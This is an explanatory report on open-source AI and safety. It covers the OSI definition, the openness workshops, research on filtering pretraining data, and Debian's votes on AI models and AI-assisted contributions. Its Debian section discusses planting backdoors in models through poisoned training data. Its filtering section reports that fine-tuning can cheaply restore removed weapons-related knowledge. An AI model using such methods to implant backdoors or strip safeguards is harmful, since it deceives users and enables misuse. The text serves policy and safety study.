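- For public data, which others can inspect as long as it stays available, developers must say where to find it.
- For data that others can obtain, sometimes for a fee, they must say where to get it.
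- For data that they cannot share, such as patients' records, they must give a detailed description, so that a hospital, for example, could build a dataset with the same structure from its own records.

The Open Source Initiative's *Takeaways from the “Defining Open AI” community workshop* reports that participants in a 2023 workshop had already asked whether personal and health data would need exceptions that were "open with restrictions". Patients may agree to let researchers train a model on their records but not to let anyone publish them. Copyright raises a similar problem, because European law allows developers to train on some protected works but not to redistribute them. The OSI also wanted to respect the rules that protect much Indigenous knowledge, and those rules do not fit the usual terms for sharing.

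Privacy and law only partly explain why the definition doesn't require open data, since developers could still choose data that everyone can share. The OSI argued that requiring open data would confine Open Source AI to a tiny niche, while makers of closed models trained on far more. It also relied on the working groups' view that the code for training and data processing mattered more for modifying a model than the data itself. Critics replied that people need the data to understand and reproduce a model. The same question later divided Debian's developers.

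The Free Software Foundation treats medical data differently from the OSI. In a slide presentation, *What is Open Source AI*, Maffulli (2025) quotes the foundation's view that developers may have valid moral reasons to withhold such data. The foundation would still call the whole application "nonfree", but says using it "could be ethically excusable". It therefore separates the definition completely from the ethical judgement. The OSI does the same for harmful use, but it adjusted its definition to accommodate privacy. Patients' records stay private under either approach, and the two organisations disagree about what to call the model.

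The OSI can defend treating withheld training data differently from use restrictions. A user without the original data can still run, change and share the model, whereas a use restriction directly takes away part of a freedom. Developers also choose to impose use restrictions, but the law may prevent them from publishing data such as medical records.

The point about choice fails where a law requires the restriction. The California AI Transparency Act, for example, requires a licence term on marking AI-generated content. A model with that term would apparently fail the definition, because users could not modify it "for any purpose". The OSI would then accommodate a law that forbids sharing data, but not one that requires a limit on modification. It could answer that a model under such a law is not open source, as the Free Software Foundation concludes about models with private data.

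### The requests for safety standards and restricted licences

Some readers thought that the definition should address safety. InfoQ's *OSI Releases New Definition for Open Source AI*, a news report for software developers, quotes a comment by Seth Khon, who welcomed the transparency but worried that the framework "lacks explicit considerations for safety". Khon suggested adding standards or guidelines for responsible use, especially where the stakes are high.

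The OSI calls safety a separate conversation, but it also argues that disclosure helps with safety. In its 2025 report, it says people who build on a model need information about its training data to check for bias and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the data. Disclosure helps with faulty models but does much less about deliberate misuse, as in the deepfake project.

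Khon's suggestion would conflict with the four freedoms if the standard required developers to forbid dangerous uses, but not if it required them to publish their safety tests, because users would gain information and lose no permission. The OSI already asks for detailed information about data and for the code used in validation and testing, so its argument for keeping ethics separate does not explain why it could not also ask for test results.

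There are practical reasons for caution about adding a safety requirement to the definition. After the volunteers struggled to find documents for 13 systems, the OSI decided to review licences and other legal terms rather than certify individual systems. Someone would have to judge whether a developer's safety tests were adequate, which is harder than reading a licence. If the definition set a minimum safety standard, a model could also lose its open-source status when a researcher found a new danger. Requiring developers to publish whatever tests they had run would avoid most of these problems, although a developer who had run none would have nothing to disclose.

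Open Future objects to how the definition treats licences with use restrictions. *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) praises the definition for setting a minimum standard of transparency but calls it "conservative". Open Future argues that developers share a substantial proportion of models under responsible AI licences, and that this can still be "a meaningful form of openness". BLOOM, for example, has such a licence, but researchers can inspect its data and code and train it further, which gives them more than many models with permissive licences and undisclosed data.

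The OSI could agree that BLOOM is meaningfully open and still deny that it is open source. Open Future would have preferred several tiers to a single threshold, as in the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which ranks models by how much their developers release. Open Future proposes tiers to settle the dispute over data, but they could also give models such as BLOOM a recognised place below full open source.

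A single threshold has advantages too. The OSI doesn't have to judge whether a company restricts a model for safety or to protect its business. Meta, which calls its Llama models open source despite their restrictions, publicly disagreed with the new definition and said the restrictions help keep people safe. Open Future takes Meta's reaction as a sign that the definition is already putting pressure on companies that use the term "open source" loosely. If the definition had several tiers, a company could more easily keep calling a lower-tier model open source.

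### The complaint that the process was unfair

The OSI lists the objections to its process without comment. Critics said that the process was undemocratic, that the organisers had chosen the volunteers in a biased way, that voting was the wrong method and that the results showed no consensus. Some companies complained that the process moved too fast and too publicly for them to agree on an official position.

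The votes were advisory. They were meant to show which components people considered important, and anyone could then challenge the results in the forum. Members voted under their initials in a public spreadsheet. In September 2024 someone noticed that only the Llama 2 group had been able to vote −1 on a component. The organisers removed those votes, recounted and got the same results.

The OSI also accepted some of the criticism. It acknowledged that the fast pace had sometimes hindered consensus, and that taking feedback only in public had put some participants at a disadvantage. It recommended a longer timetable for future work.

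The recount addresses the error in the voting, but it cannot show what people thought about a question nobody asked them. The phrase "for any purpose", which excludes use restrictions, comes from the free software tradition, and participants in the 2023 workshops carried it over to AI. The OSI did not ask those participants to make their names public. The definition is therefore weak evidence of how open-source developers in general would rank openness against safety.

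A wider vote might well have produced the same wording, because most of the public criticism came from people who wanted the OSI to be stricter about openness. FOSS Force (2025), a news site about free and open-source software, lists three main complaints, none of them about safety: that the definition does not require open training data, that "open source" should not apply to AI at all, and that using it this way dilutes the term. Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, was still among the critics a year after the AI definition was released.

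### The state of the definition in late 2026

The OSI has not revised version 1.0, although it had planned for a committee to suggest changes every quarter. In January 2025 Maffulli proposed that a working group collect the major problems that year and that the OSI fix them by the last quarter of 2026. His presentation listed complaints about the name, the process, the training data and the OSI's mission, and the opposite complaint that the definition was too restrictive, but it did not list the absence of safety standards.

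*12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), the programme entry for an All Things Open conference session, says that in October 2025 people were making recommendations to the OSI's board on steps towards an updated version of the definition. Maffulli left the organisation that month. FOSS Force reported that his successor, Duane O'Brien, was taking over a community still concerned about the definition.

Licence reviews may settle some details first. Version 1.0 requires developers to release model weights on OSI-approved terms, but in December 2025 the OSI was still reviewing the first AI licence that its board described as "serious", according to the minutes in the Open Source Initiative's *2025-12-19 Board Meeting* (2025). The OSI can show which conditions on weights it accepts by approving or rejecting such licences, without changing the definition.

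Discussion of the definition resumed in autumn 2026. The OSI had appointed a researcher, Gabriel Toscano, to a two-year fellowship leading its work on AI, and it scheduled small meetings in Raleigh and Barcelona for October. The OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) invites participants to help shape the definition's future. The meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, so participants may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. The stated aims include finding points of agreement and disagreement, but they don't mention safety or use restrictions.

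The Open Source Initiative has given no sign that it will reconsider licences like BLOOM's. In a September article, it wrote that Open Source AI lets people exercise all four freedoms "without restriction". On 1 December, the menu on *ATO 2026* (2026), its post about a conference talk, still listed version 1.0 of the definition.

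## Workshops that sought safety through openness

The Open Source Initiative treats safety as a separate issue, but many people in the open movement see openness as one of the main ways to make AI safe. In October 2023, alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit, Mozilla and Columbia University coordinated the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, a public letter that argued for this view. Its 1,821 signatories included Maffulli, Catherine Stihler of Creative Commons and Paul Keller of Open Future.

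The letter concedes that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly, but argues that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It ends with the slogan "openness is an antidote, not a poison". It most directly attacks the claim that tight proprietary control is the only way to prevent large-scale harm. Someone could reject that claim and still want developers to withhold a few models, and the signatories acknowledged differing views on how to release open-source AI.

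### The Columbia Convening of November 2024

A year later, Mozilla and Columbia's Institute of Global Politics tried to turn the slogan into practical work. On 19 November 2024 they brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports the results. Its co-authors include staff of Meta, Google DeepMind, Mistral, Hugging Face and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies.

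A working group of twelve had spent six weeks writing a 40-page background paper. At the meeting, participants matched types of harm to technical remedies, looked for missing tools and discussed why developers do not use the tools that exist. They produced a map of safety tools, a comparison of content filters and a research agenda, which fed into the French government's AI Action Summit in February 2025. The agenda had five parts:

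- finding the stages of development at which affected communities can usefully contribute;
- building content filters that developers can adjust and that cover more languages and media;
- mapping the open safety tools and the gaps between them;
- making agents safe, meaning AI systems that act on a user's behalf;
- identifying harms that the usual lists of AI risks leave out.

François and colleagues argue that open models help developers because those who run their own copy control all the safety tools around it, and no supplier can change the model without warning. Outsiders can also examine how the model works. François and colleagues add that safety depends on the whole system and its use, so nobody can call a model safe in the abstract. For example, an error rate that a school could tolerate might be unacceptable in a hospital.

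They also admit that the available safety tools have gaps. They found no open benchmark for testing a model specifically for child safety. Existing tools can recognise known abuse images but miss new or synthetic ones, and laws against possessing such images make it hard to share data for better tools. Most filters handle only text, often only in English. Early versions of Perspective, a Google service that rates comments for toxicity, gave higher scores to comments containing words such as "Muslim" or "gay". A developer with an open filter can look for the cause of such a fault and retrain the filter, while the user of a hosted filter can only report it.

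Agents create a further problem, because harmless steps can add up to a harmful plan. A banking agent might be allowed to view balances, save payment details and schedule small transfers. It could then split one large payment into several that each avoid the bank's checks. A filter that evaluates one action at a time would miss this.

### Whether "do not release" was a possible answer

The convening dealt mainly with developers who build products on open models. It covered accidents and deliberate misuse by people with little skill. It left out attacks by skilled adversaries, most measures a developer could take before or during a model's initial training, and accountability for harm, which François and colleagues call critical but out of scope.

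Their map has five columns: data for tuning and evaluation, model tuning, filtering, evaluation and monitoring. All five apply to an existing model that the product developer can obtain. A participant who thought a certain model should stay private could have said so in discussion, but the map had no place for that view.

François and colleagues had good reason for this choice, because they thought the debate about openness had concentrated on malicious people and neglected careless deployment, which causes many of today's most pressing harms. Their example is medical transcription tools that have added imaginary treatments to patients' records. Developers of such products cannot decide whether Meta or Mistral publishes a model, so a list of things they can do is more useful to them than advice about release.

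The choice limits the conclusion, however. The convening made a strong case that openness helps people who want their systems to be safe. The clinic that summarises patients' letters, for example, could test an open model on its own letters, add a filter and correct the filter's mistakes. But openness gives the same control to someone who wants the poison from the chemistry model, and they would simply leave the filter out. The convening mostly studied what users like the clinic would do with that control.

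François and colleagues also wanted the meaning of safety to cover pollution, policing and military targeting as well as offensive or biased output. This makes it harder to claim that openness and safety support each other. If anyone may use a model for any purpose, an army can use it too, and better filters don't protect the people the army targets.

### The 2026 workshop and its four tensions

Participants in a later workshop did propose limits on release. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, which the workshop's organisers presented at a conference in June 2026, reports that 75 people registered. Of these, 41 worked in universities, 15 in civil society, 11 in industry, seven in government and one at a foundation. Most lived in the United States. Mozilla helped pay for the event, and the paper's co-authors include Widder and an Open Source Initiative employee.

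After a day of talks, participants spent the second day in groups of seven to nine. Each group described the world it wanted in ten years and the part AI should play in it, then proposed actions to bring that world about, and finally listed research questions. The organisers did not seek consensus, because pressure to agree can silence people with minority views.

The groups largely agreed that they wanted a future with shared prosperity, democratic control of AI and respect for people's choices about their data, but they differed on what actions to take. The researchers later searched the notes for proposals that could not easily coexist and grouped them into four tensions.

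| Question | One answer | The other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is openness an end or a means? | It is worth maximising for its own sake | It is valuable when it serves aims such as equity |
| What should come first? | Publishing more models and data | Helping people to use what is available |
| Is openness mandatory? | Yes, and the law should compel it | No, some models and data need limits |
| Is openness enough? | It will itself bring about shared control | Its value depends on who builds, governs and uses the system |

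The researchers inferred most of these tensions from the written proposals, because participants rarely disagreed openly. Nobody voted, so the results cannot show how many people held each view.

The first tension is over how the law should treat developers. Someone suggested a "safe harbor for open developers", which would legally protect them from penalties for releasing a model, while someone else wanted developers to be liable for foreseeable harms. Another proposal was to hold open models to no higher ethical standards than closed ones. One group wrote that open meant inclusive and unbiased.

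A law could combine the last two proposals by protecting developers who had tested a model and taken agreed precautions. That would not settle the hard case of the volunteers with the chemistry model, who have tested it and found the poison, so the harm is foreseeable. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether to treat the release as acceptable by including the volunteers in this safe harbour, or discourage it by excluding them. Liability would also be a heavier burden for a volunteer project than for a company with lawyers.

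Mandatory and conditional openness conflict less if they apply to different groups. Several proposals to make openness mandatory were aimed at companies, while the exceptions were meant to protect marginalised communities. Parliament could require a large company to open its model and still let a community keep its recordings private. Similarly, the workshop's proposals on public purchasing would make publicly funded systems open by default, with narrow exceptions where openness could endanger vulnerable groups.

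But the most capable models tend to belong to large companies. A law that compelled those companies to publish their models would cover the ones most likely to help someone make a weapon, unless it made an exception for dangerous abilities as well as for vulnerable people. Participants also proposed ways to withdraw a model, but nobody can do that once others have downloaded it. A legislature would therefore have to settle the exceptions before requiring publication.

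The organisers also warn that leaving these questions unsettled lets a company choose the degree of openness that suits its business and call it responsible, because people can give respectable reasons for almost any degree. They propose ongoing public negotiation over the trade-offs. This would make a company's reasons easier to challenge, but a project that must decide about a release next month would still need a rule.

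### Judging a release by its setting

Anyone who treats openness as a means needs a way to tell whether a release achieves its ends. Paris and Rismani offer one by separating three things that people often call openness: the properties of a release, such as its licence and the files it includes; what people can do with the model; and the effect they hope for, such as autonomy. A licence may allow everyone to modify a model that only rich organisations can afford to retrain. Such a release has the right properties, but most people cannot do what the licence permits, which Paris and Rismani call a "failure of openness".

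They borrow their method from system safety, a branch of engineering that traces accidents to the way people, machines and institutions interact, as well as to broken parts. Their invented example is a language model for a minority dialect. An organisation publishes the weights, code and data under terms that let anyone change them, hoping that speakers will adapt the model for local schools and services. This could fail in several ways:

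- The speakers may lack the money or technical knowledge to adapt the model.
- Regulations may restrict their digital services, or experts may never discuss the technology in their dialect.
- They may not know that "open source" means they can change the model.
- Another organisation may own the training data and refuse to publish later versions.
- Local institutions may adapt the model once but be unable to maintain it without its original developer.

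An assessor who checked only the licence and the list of files would miss all these problems. The argument against the idea that open means inclusive is persuasive, but it rests on an imagined case, and Paris and Rismani have not tried the method on a real release.

In Paris and Rismani's example, openness fails because the intended users can do too little. The worry with the chemistry model is that openness will work as promised for someone who would misuse it. Their method can cover this case if assessors count that person among the likely users. Paris and Rismani say that a release can introduce new risks when developers ignore its context, but they do not work through such a case.

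Their last lesson is also harder to apply to misuse. Safety engineers expect systems to drift into more dangerous states, so they monitor and correct them. The publisher of an open-weight model can't monitor or correct private copies, so any protection against a hostile user has to be built into the model before release and withstand that user's attempts to remove it.

### Filtering the training data

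One way to provide such protection is to keep a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They worked mainly at EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The original idea came from EleutherAI's Stella Biderman, who had also signed Mozilla's letter.

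The researchers used a stand-in for truly dangerous knowledge. They chose the biology section of WMDP, a public multiple-choice test whose questions are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. They then filtered the training data in two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 scientific documents. A simple program searched the training data for these terms and kept every document that contained fewer than two of them. About 92% of documents passed.
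2. A small AI classifier read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), using unfiltered data for some of them. For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the first stage had flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main training phase.

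A model can do well on the original four-option test without knowing any biology, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

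The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of biological texts they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also broke those safeguards, but it did not restore the removed knowledge in the filtered models. The clinic could therefore train a filtered model on its letters without accidentally restoring the dangerous knowledge.

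Filtering also fits the movement's rules better than a use restriction does. It resembles a programmer's choice not to write a feature, which Stallman allows, so the developer can still publish the model with all four freedoms. The model may be less useful in some fields, but its licence doesn't restrict how people use it.

### How much it costs to undo

O'Brien and colleagues were not sure that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is enough. Someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand. They expected suitable data to be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP team reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests.

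Later work confirms that computing power is not much of a barrier. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for an attacker who already has the right data and the skill to use it.

In their own experiment, they trained models of a kind biologists use to predict the properties of proteins, with up to 3 billion parameters, and left viral proteins out of the data. The filtered models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins and stayed about as good at others, and the gap widened as the models grew. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability, for at most about $80 of computing time. Most of the relevant data was already public, so the obstacle O'Brien and colleagues had hoped for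 was largely absent.

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard, and that developers may also have to control access to the models or the data. They are more hopeful about controlling data, because their models did not simply generalize from the other virus families to the missing ones. For the open movement, this moves the conflict from weights to data, since biologists could publish the weights more safely if they restricted some of the sequence databases that open science has worked to make public.

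Two other teams have looked for stronger methods. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. A page about growing vegetables may mention food poisoning, and a document filter has to keep or discard the entire page. The team's models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they tried instead to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology.

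The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, ended up no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents gave a ratio of about 1/30. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much text as it did for a model that had learned medicine and then undergone "unlearning", a treatment meant to remove it. For document filtering, the figure was only 1.5 times, far less than the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The two experiments used different models, subjects and comparison methods, so neither ratio reliably predicts how a much larger model would behave.

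In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression, repeatedly adjusting the model during training to make its predictions of medical text worse. In a 1-billion-parameter model, restoring medical knowledge then took over 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. Another re-examination of the *Deep Ignorance* models, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), warns that removing the data does not in itself guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn it.

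Even a twentyfold increase on $80 would bring the cost to only $1,600, which would deter a curious teenager but not a well-funded group. Honest users would face the same cost. Paris and Rismani would count it as a failure of openness if a vaccine laboratory could not afford to adapt a model, but many attackers can also pay a price that the laboratory can easily afford. The safeguard works best when the attacker lacks something the laboratory has, such as data or expertise.

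### The conflicts that remain

Filtering does little when the user supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question, the models used it well. A safeguard added after training made the models less able to use such passages, but no combination of safeguards the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together. They point out that a person who can find the passage may not need much help from the model. This is less reassuring for a planning tool, which is useful for what it does with the information it receives.

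Filtering training data is also poorly suited to harms that require no rare knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that earlier attempts to make models safer by removing toxic text sometimes left them easier to manipulate. They suspect that filtering can suppress precise scientific facts but not general tendencies, such as a willingness to insult people or obey harmful requests. Filtering seems unlikely to help with the deepfake project, since a program can learn to copy faces from ordinary pictures.

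When dangerous knowledge is also useful, filtering it out of the training data takes it from everyone. A model without medical knowledge is no use to a clinic, and one of Rathi and Radford's filtered models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. They were able to train their models to refuse medical questions, and the models trained on text with individual words removed learned this especially well, but a developer would have to remember to do it. Without that training, a model filtered to prevent deliberate harm could give an honest user confident nonsense.

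Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether developers can separate abilities as closely connected as attacking and defending computer networks, and whether a model could develop a dangerous ability from data that a filter had correctly judged harmless. The volunteers with the chemistry model might face both problems if the reactions that make the banned poison also make medicines. Removing those reactions from the training data would disappoint the 2,000 laboratories, and leaving them in might let the model work out the recipe.

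The researchers wanted to make open release safer, but they withheld some of their own work. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but not the documents they had removed, which would have given others a ready-made collection of the material in question. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their weights, filtered data and fine-tuning code. They judged that other scientists needed to know how weak the safeguard was, but did not need everything required to repeat the work.

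Filtering could still change the volunteers' decision. Suppose they retrain the model without the material on poisons, and it no longer produces the recipe. Under a rule against publishing models that give instructions for a banned weapon, the new version passes if the testers only ask it questions, but it may fail if they also spend $100 on fine-tuning. A community that adopts such a rule has to say in advance how hard its testers should try to get the instructions.

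## Debian's votes on AI models and AI-written contributions

AI developers filter training data to protect the public from people who might misuse a model, but in 2025 members of Debian worried that a model's own maker might tamper with it before anyone downloads it. Debian's volunteers assemble an operating system from free software, most of it written by other projects. They settle disputed policies by general resolution, a vote in which all Debian developers may rank the options. A 2025 resolution on which AI models count as free software never reached a vote. A vote in August 2026 decided whether people may use AI when they work on Debian.

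### Whether a model without its training data is free software

Debian's official system is the part of its archive called "main". Software must meet the Debian Free Software Guidelines, on which the Open Source Definition was based, to enter main. A separate section called "non-free" holds packages that fail the guidelines but that Debian may distribute. The guidelines require source code, and their drafters had ordinary programs in mind.

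Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) records a rule for AI models that the developer Mo Zhou proposed in April 2025. A model released under a free licence but without its original training data or training program would fail the guidelines and could not enter main. The proposal did not say whether non-free could carry such models. Eight developers seconded it. Timo Röhling supported it in *Re: Proposal* (2025) and quoted the full draft, which covered image and speech models as well as language models, but not the ordinary software that runs them. The rule was stricter than the Open Source Initiative's definition, which lets developers describe data that they cannot share.

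The dispute was over what counts as a model's source code. Debian's developers usually apply a test from the GPL, which defines source code as the form people prefer for changing a program. For an ordinary program, that is the readable text a programmer edits, not the machine code compiled from it. Zhou thought the equivalent for a model was its training data. Others thought it was the weights, because people often change a model by training it further, which doesn't require the original data. Stefano Zacchiroli suggested in another reply, also titled *Re: Proposal* (2025), that a model might be the first kind of software with several source codes, one for people who fine-tune it and another for people who retrain it from scratch.

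Three developers offered alternatives.

Sam Hartman would have accepted weights in some cases. His text, which Mahinovs (2025) quotes in *Re: Proposal Alternative*, allowed a base model together with the data for any fine-tuning, or even a model with only the tools for further training, if its makers actually modified it that way. The weights would not be enough if the makers kept a better form for modification to themselves, such as private data that a company went back to whenever it wanted a serious change.

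Aigars Mahinovs suggested that Debian simply endorse the Open Source Initiative's definition.

Thorsten Glaser wanted stricter rules than Zhou. Under Glaser's *Counter-Proposal* (2025), a model could enter main only if all the works used to train it were lawfully obtained, available for inspection and under free licences. Debian would also have to train the model itself when building the package, or somebody else would have to be able to repeat the training and get effectively the same model. Glaser also wanted Debian to treat a generative model's output as derived from its training data, so a program written with the help of a nonfree model could never enter main.

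In *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, geofft (2025), a reader of LWN, a news site for Linux developers, called this last idea "hugely impractical". So many programmers already used AI tools that Debian would have to make every project it packages give them up. The reader also thought Glaser's view of copyright went further than the law and could hurt free software. Free software developers often study how a proprietary program behaves and write their own version, which they can do only because the law does not treat everything they learned from as part of the result.

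### Why hidden data makes a backdoor hard to repair

Russ Allbery, a Debian developer, made the fullest case for requiring the data in a May 2025 message, again titled *Re: Proposal*. Someone who controls a small part of a model's training data can implant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model respond in a chosen way to particular prompts. Researchers had already shown this for language models and, long before that, for image classifiers. Allbery also expected companies to have a commercial motive, since a company could train the model it releases to describe the company's products favourably.

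Suppose a model for reviewing computer code has learned to approve any program that contains a certain odd phrase. People with the training data could search for examples that pair the phrase with approval, delete them and, if the model was small, retrain it without them. If they had only the weights, they would have billions of numbers, none labelled with its purpose, and would have to work out from the model's behaviour that something was wrong. Allbery claimed only that having the data makes the search possible, not that it makes a backdoor easy to find.

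He saw this as an ordinary consequence of software freedom. A free program may contain advertising, but its users may remove it, and they need the source code to do so.

In *withdrawing Proposal A*, Zhou said he would demonstrate how to put a backdoor into a toy model using a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer, and only software and data already in Debian's main archive. He would then ask people who considered the weights the preferred form for modification to repair the model by editing its weights. He also pointed out that many other systems build on Debian and would inherit a compromised model.

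The argument against accepting a description in place of the data is strong. People who are told only that a dataset contains two million code reviews can't search it for the few that someone planted. Publishing the data also has a weakness, because a dishonest maker could leave the planted examples out of the published copy. To detect this, someone would have to rebuild the model from that copy and notice that it behaved differently. Glaser's requirement for repeatable training would help with this, and Zhou's text contained no similar requirement.

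Rebuilding is also the hardest part for large models. Pappacoda (2025), one of the developers who had seconded Zhou's proposal, concluded in his talk *why you cannot apt install an llm yet* that language models were too large for Debian to retrain, but added that many other AI models are smaller. Debian might be able to find a backdoor in a handwriting recognition model and rebuild the model without it, whereas it might use the data to find a problem in a large language model and still be unable to fix it.

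In this debate, safety was a reason to demand more openness, because the danger to users came from the supplier. That reasoning does not apply to deliberate misuse. Open training data could even make the hypothetical chemistry model more dangerous, because the volunteers would have to publish the documents that taught it the poison recipe. They could avoid publishing those documents by filtering them out before training.

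Safety was only one of Allbery's reasons. He also wanted the source so that people could see how a model was built. He thought it was unethical to train language models on artists' work without their consent, because the models then compete with the artists. He was more willing to accept training a program to recognise cats from photographs, which he thought was probably lawful without the photographers' permission. But he still would not call the program free, because Debian could not distribute the photographs.

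### The withdrawal

Allbery had himself raised the main practical objection in April. In a message quoted in a reply by Zacchiroli (2025), he doubted that a data requirement was practical unless Debian stopped packaging software that uses machine learning, which would fit badly with its aim of being a universal operating system. By May he still thought the difficulties were serious, but not a good enough excuse to give up on source code.

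Zhou withdrew the proposal in early May 2025. He thought the community was "underprepared" and that a vote would produce an unconvincing result. People with other views had not had enough time to write their own options. Nobody knew which existing packages the rule would remove, and Zhou wanted to scan the whole archive for files that might contain a model. He estimated that the scan and the backdoor demonstration would take a couple of months.

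Hartman's alternative did not have enough seconds to reach the ballot, and he withdrew it on 8 May to make an accidental vote less likely. He wrote in *Withdrawing my option* (2025) that he was "really sorry that we as a community were not ready for this". Because nobody voted, the messages show the range of opinion among the developers who wrote them but not how many others agreed.

### The eight options of August 2026

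The next dispute was about AI-assisted contributions to Debian. In February 2026 Lucas Nussbaum, a former leader of the project, circulated a draft resolution, *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), that borrowed from the policies of the Linux Foundation, Fedora and Matplotlib. In a message quoted in *Re: GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), Harlan Lieberman-Berg strongly urged Debian not to vote yet, because the wider free software community was still working out its views. The formal discussion began on 23 July, and voting ran from 15 to 28 August.

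The 2026 vote concerned contributors' tools, the quality of their work, accountability and the ethics of using large language models (LLMs), not whether to publish or withhold dangerous models. None of the options affected the four freedoms. The strictest option explicitly exempted AI software and programs that outside projects had written with AI help, so Debian could keep packaging them.

Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) contains the full text of the options. The ballot numbered them 1 to 8 and added "None of the above".

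| Option | What it would do | What it puts first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban | Forbid contributions made with any AI assistance, by amending Debian's Social Contract | Stability, clear copyright, training of newcomers, ethics |
| 2. Conditional permission | Allow AI-assisted work if contributors check its licensing, understand it, answer for it and disclose substantial AI use | Accountability and transparency |
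| 3. Reject as far as practical | Ask everyone to avoid LLMs, require people to write their own messages, and punish violations under the code of conduct | Harm to society and to free software communities |
| 4. Accept | Allow AI-assisted work that the contributor understands, can defend and marks as such | Individual responsibility and rules that can work in practice |
| 5. Responsible Use | Neither endorse nor prohibit AI; apply existing standards; encourage disclosure | Quality, and contributors' own judgement |
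| 6. Cautious | Encourage people to avoid AI where practical, but leave the decision to them | Human authorship and trust |
| 7. Created by humans | Forbid AI output in contributions, but allow AI for research, analysis and criticism | Mutual trust and reviewers' time |
| 8. Climate | Encourage people to avoid LLMs where practical, but leave the decision to them | The climate |

Options 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 all made contributors responsible for their work, whatever tools they had used. The disagreement was over whether this is enough. Supporters of option 7 argued that one person can generate a large change in minutes while somebody else spends hours checking it, so the work falls on people who did not choose to use AI. Option 1 added that newcomers who depend on AI may never learn enough to replace the reviewers who burn out. Option 4 said a ban would be "counter-productive and unenforceable".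 Option 1 accepted that enforcement could be hard, but trusted Debian's members to obey the ban in good faith.

The proposers of option 8 called the effect of LLMs on the climate "a deal-breaker", but their policy was much milder than one that put the climate before everything else. They condemned the use of LLMs but not the people who use them, conceded that such use can be impossible to detect, and called their text "just a position statement". Seventeen developers seconded the option, more than seconded any other.

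### How Debian counted the votes

Debian uses a version of the Condorcet method, which treats an election as a series of contests between two options at a time. Suppose a voter ranks Climate first, Cautious second, Responsible Use third and "None of the above" fourth, and leaves the rest blank. That ballot gives Climate one vote against every other option, Cautious one vote against Responsible Use, and all three one vote against "None of the above". Adding up the ballots gives the number of voters who preferred each option to each of the others. An option that wins all its contests wins the election.

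The count has three steps:

1. Enough voters must rank an option above "None of the above". The quorum is 3 × √1045 ÷ 2, or about 48.5, where 1,045 is the number of Debian developers.
2. More voters must rank the option above "None of the above" than below it. An option that changes a founding document, as the ban would have changed the Social Contract, needs three times as many above as below.
3. The options that remain face one another in pairs. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a further rule breaks the circle by discarding the narrowest defeats.

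According to Debian's *vote 002 results* (2026), 425 developers voted, about 41% of those eligible. Every option reached the quorum.

| Option | Above / below "None of the above" | Responsible Use against this option |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban | 144 / 257 (failed) | 287–115 |
| 2. Conditional permission | 267 / 139 | 203–148 |
| 3. Reject as far as practical | 176 / 230 (failed) | 272–127 |
| 4. Accept | 259 / 146 | 232–115 |
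| 5. Responsible Use | 281 / 126 | – |
| 6. Cautious | 276 / 133 | 210–130 |
| 7. Created by humans | 213 / 192 | 251–139 |
| 8. Climate | 225 / 176 | 244–154 |

Responsible Use beat every other option head-to-head, so the counters did not need the rule for resolving circular results. The paired totals do not add up to 425 because voters could rank two options equally or leave both blank. For example, 203 people preferred Responsible Use to conditional permission, 148 preferred the reverse, and the other 74 expressed no preference.

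The ban failed by a wide margin. Under the three-to-one rule, it needed support from about 301 of the 401 people who ranked it above or below "None of the above", and it got 144. It would also have failed under a simple-majority rule.

The remaining options ranked consistently in the other contests, in this order: conditional permission, Cautious, Accept, Climate, Created by humans, "None of the above", Reject as far as practical, and the ban. Conditional permission beat Cautious by only 178 to 173, so Debian's developers were almost evenly divided between allowing AI with conditions and gently discouraging it, though they clearly preferred Responsible Use to both.

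### What a ranked ballot reveals

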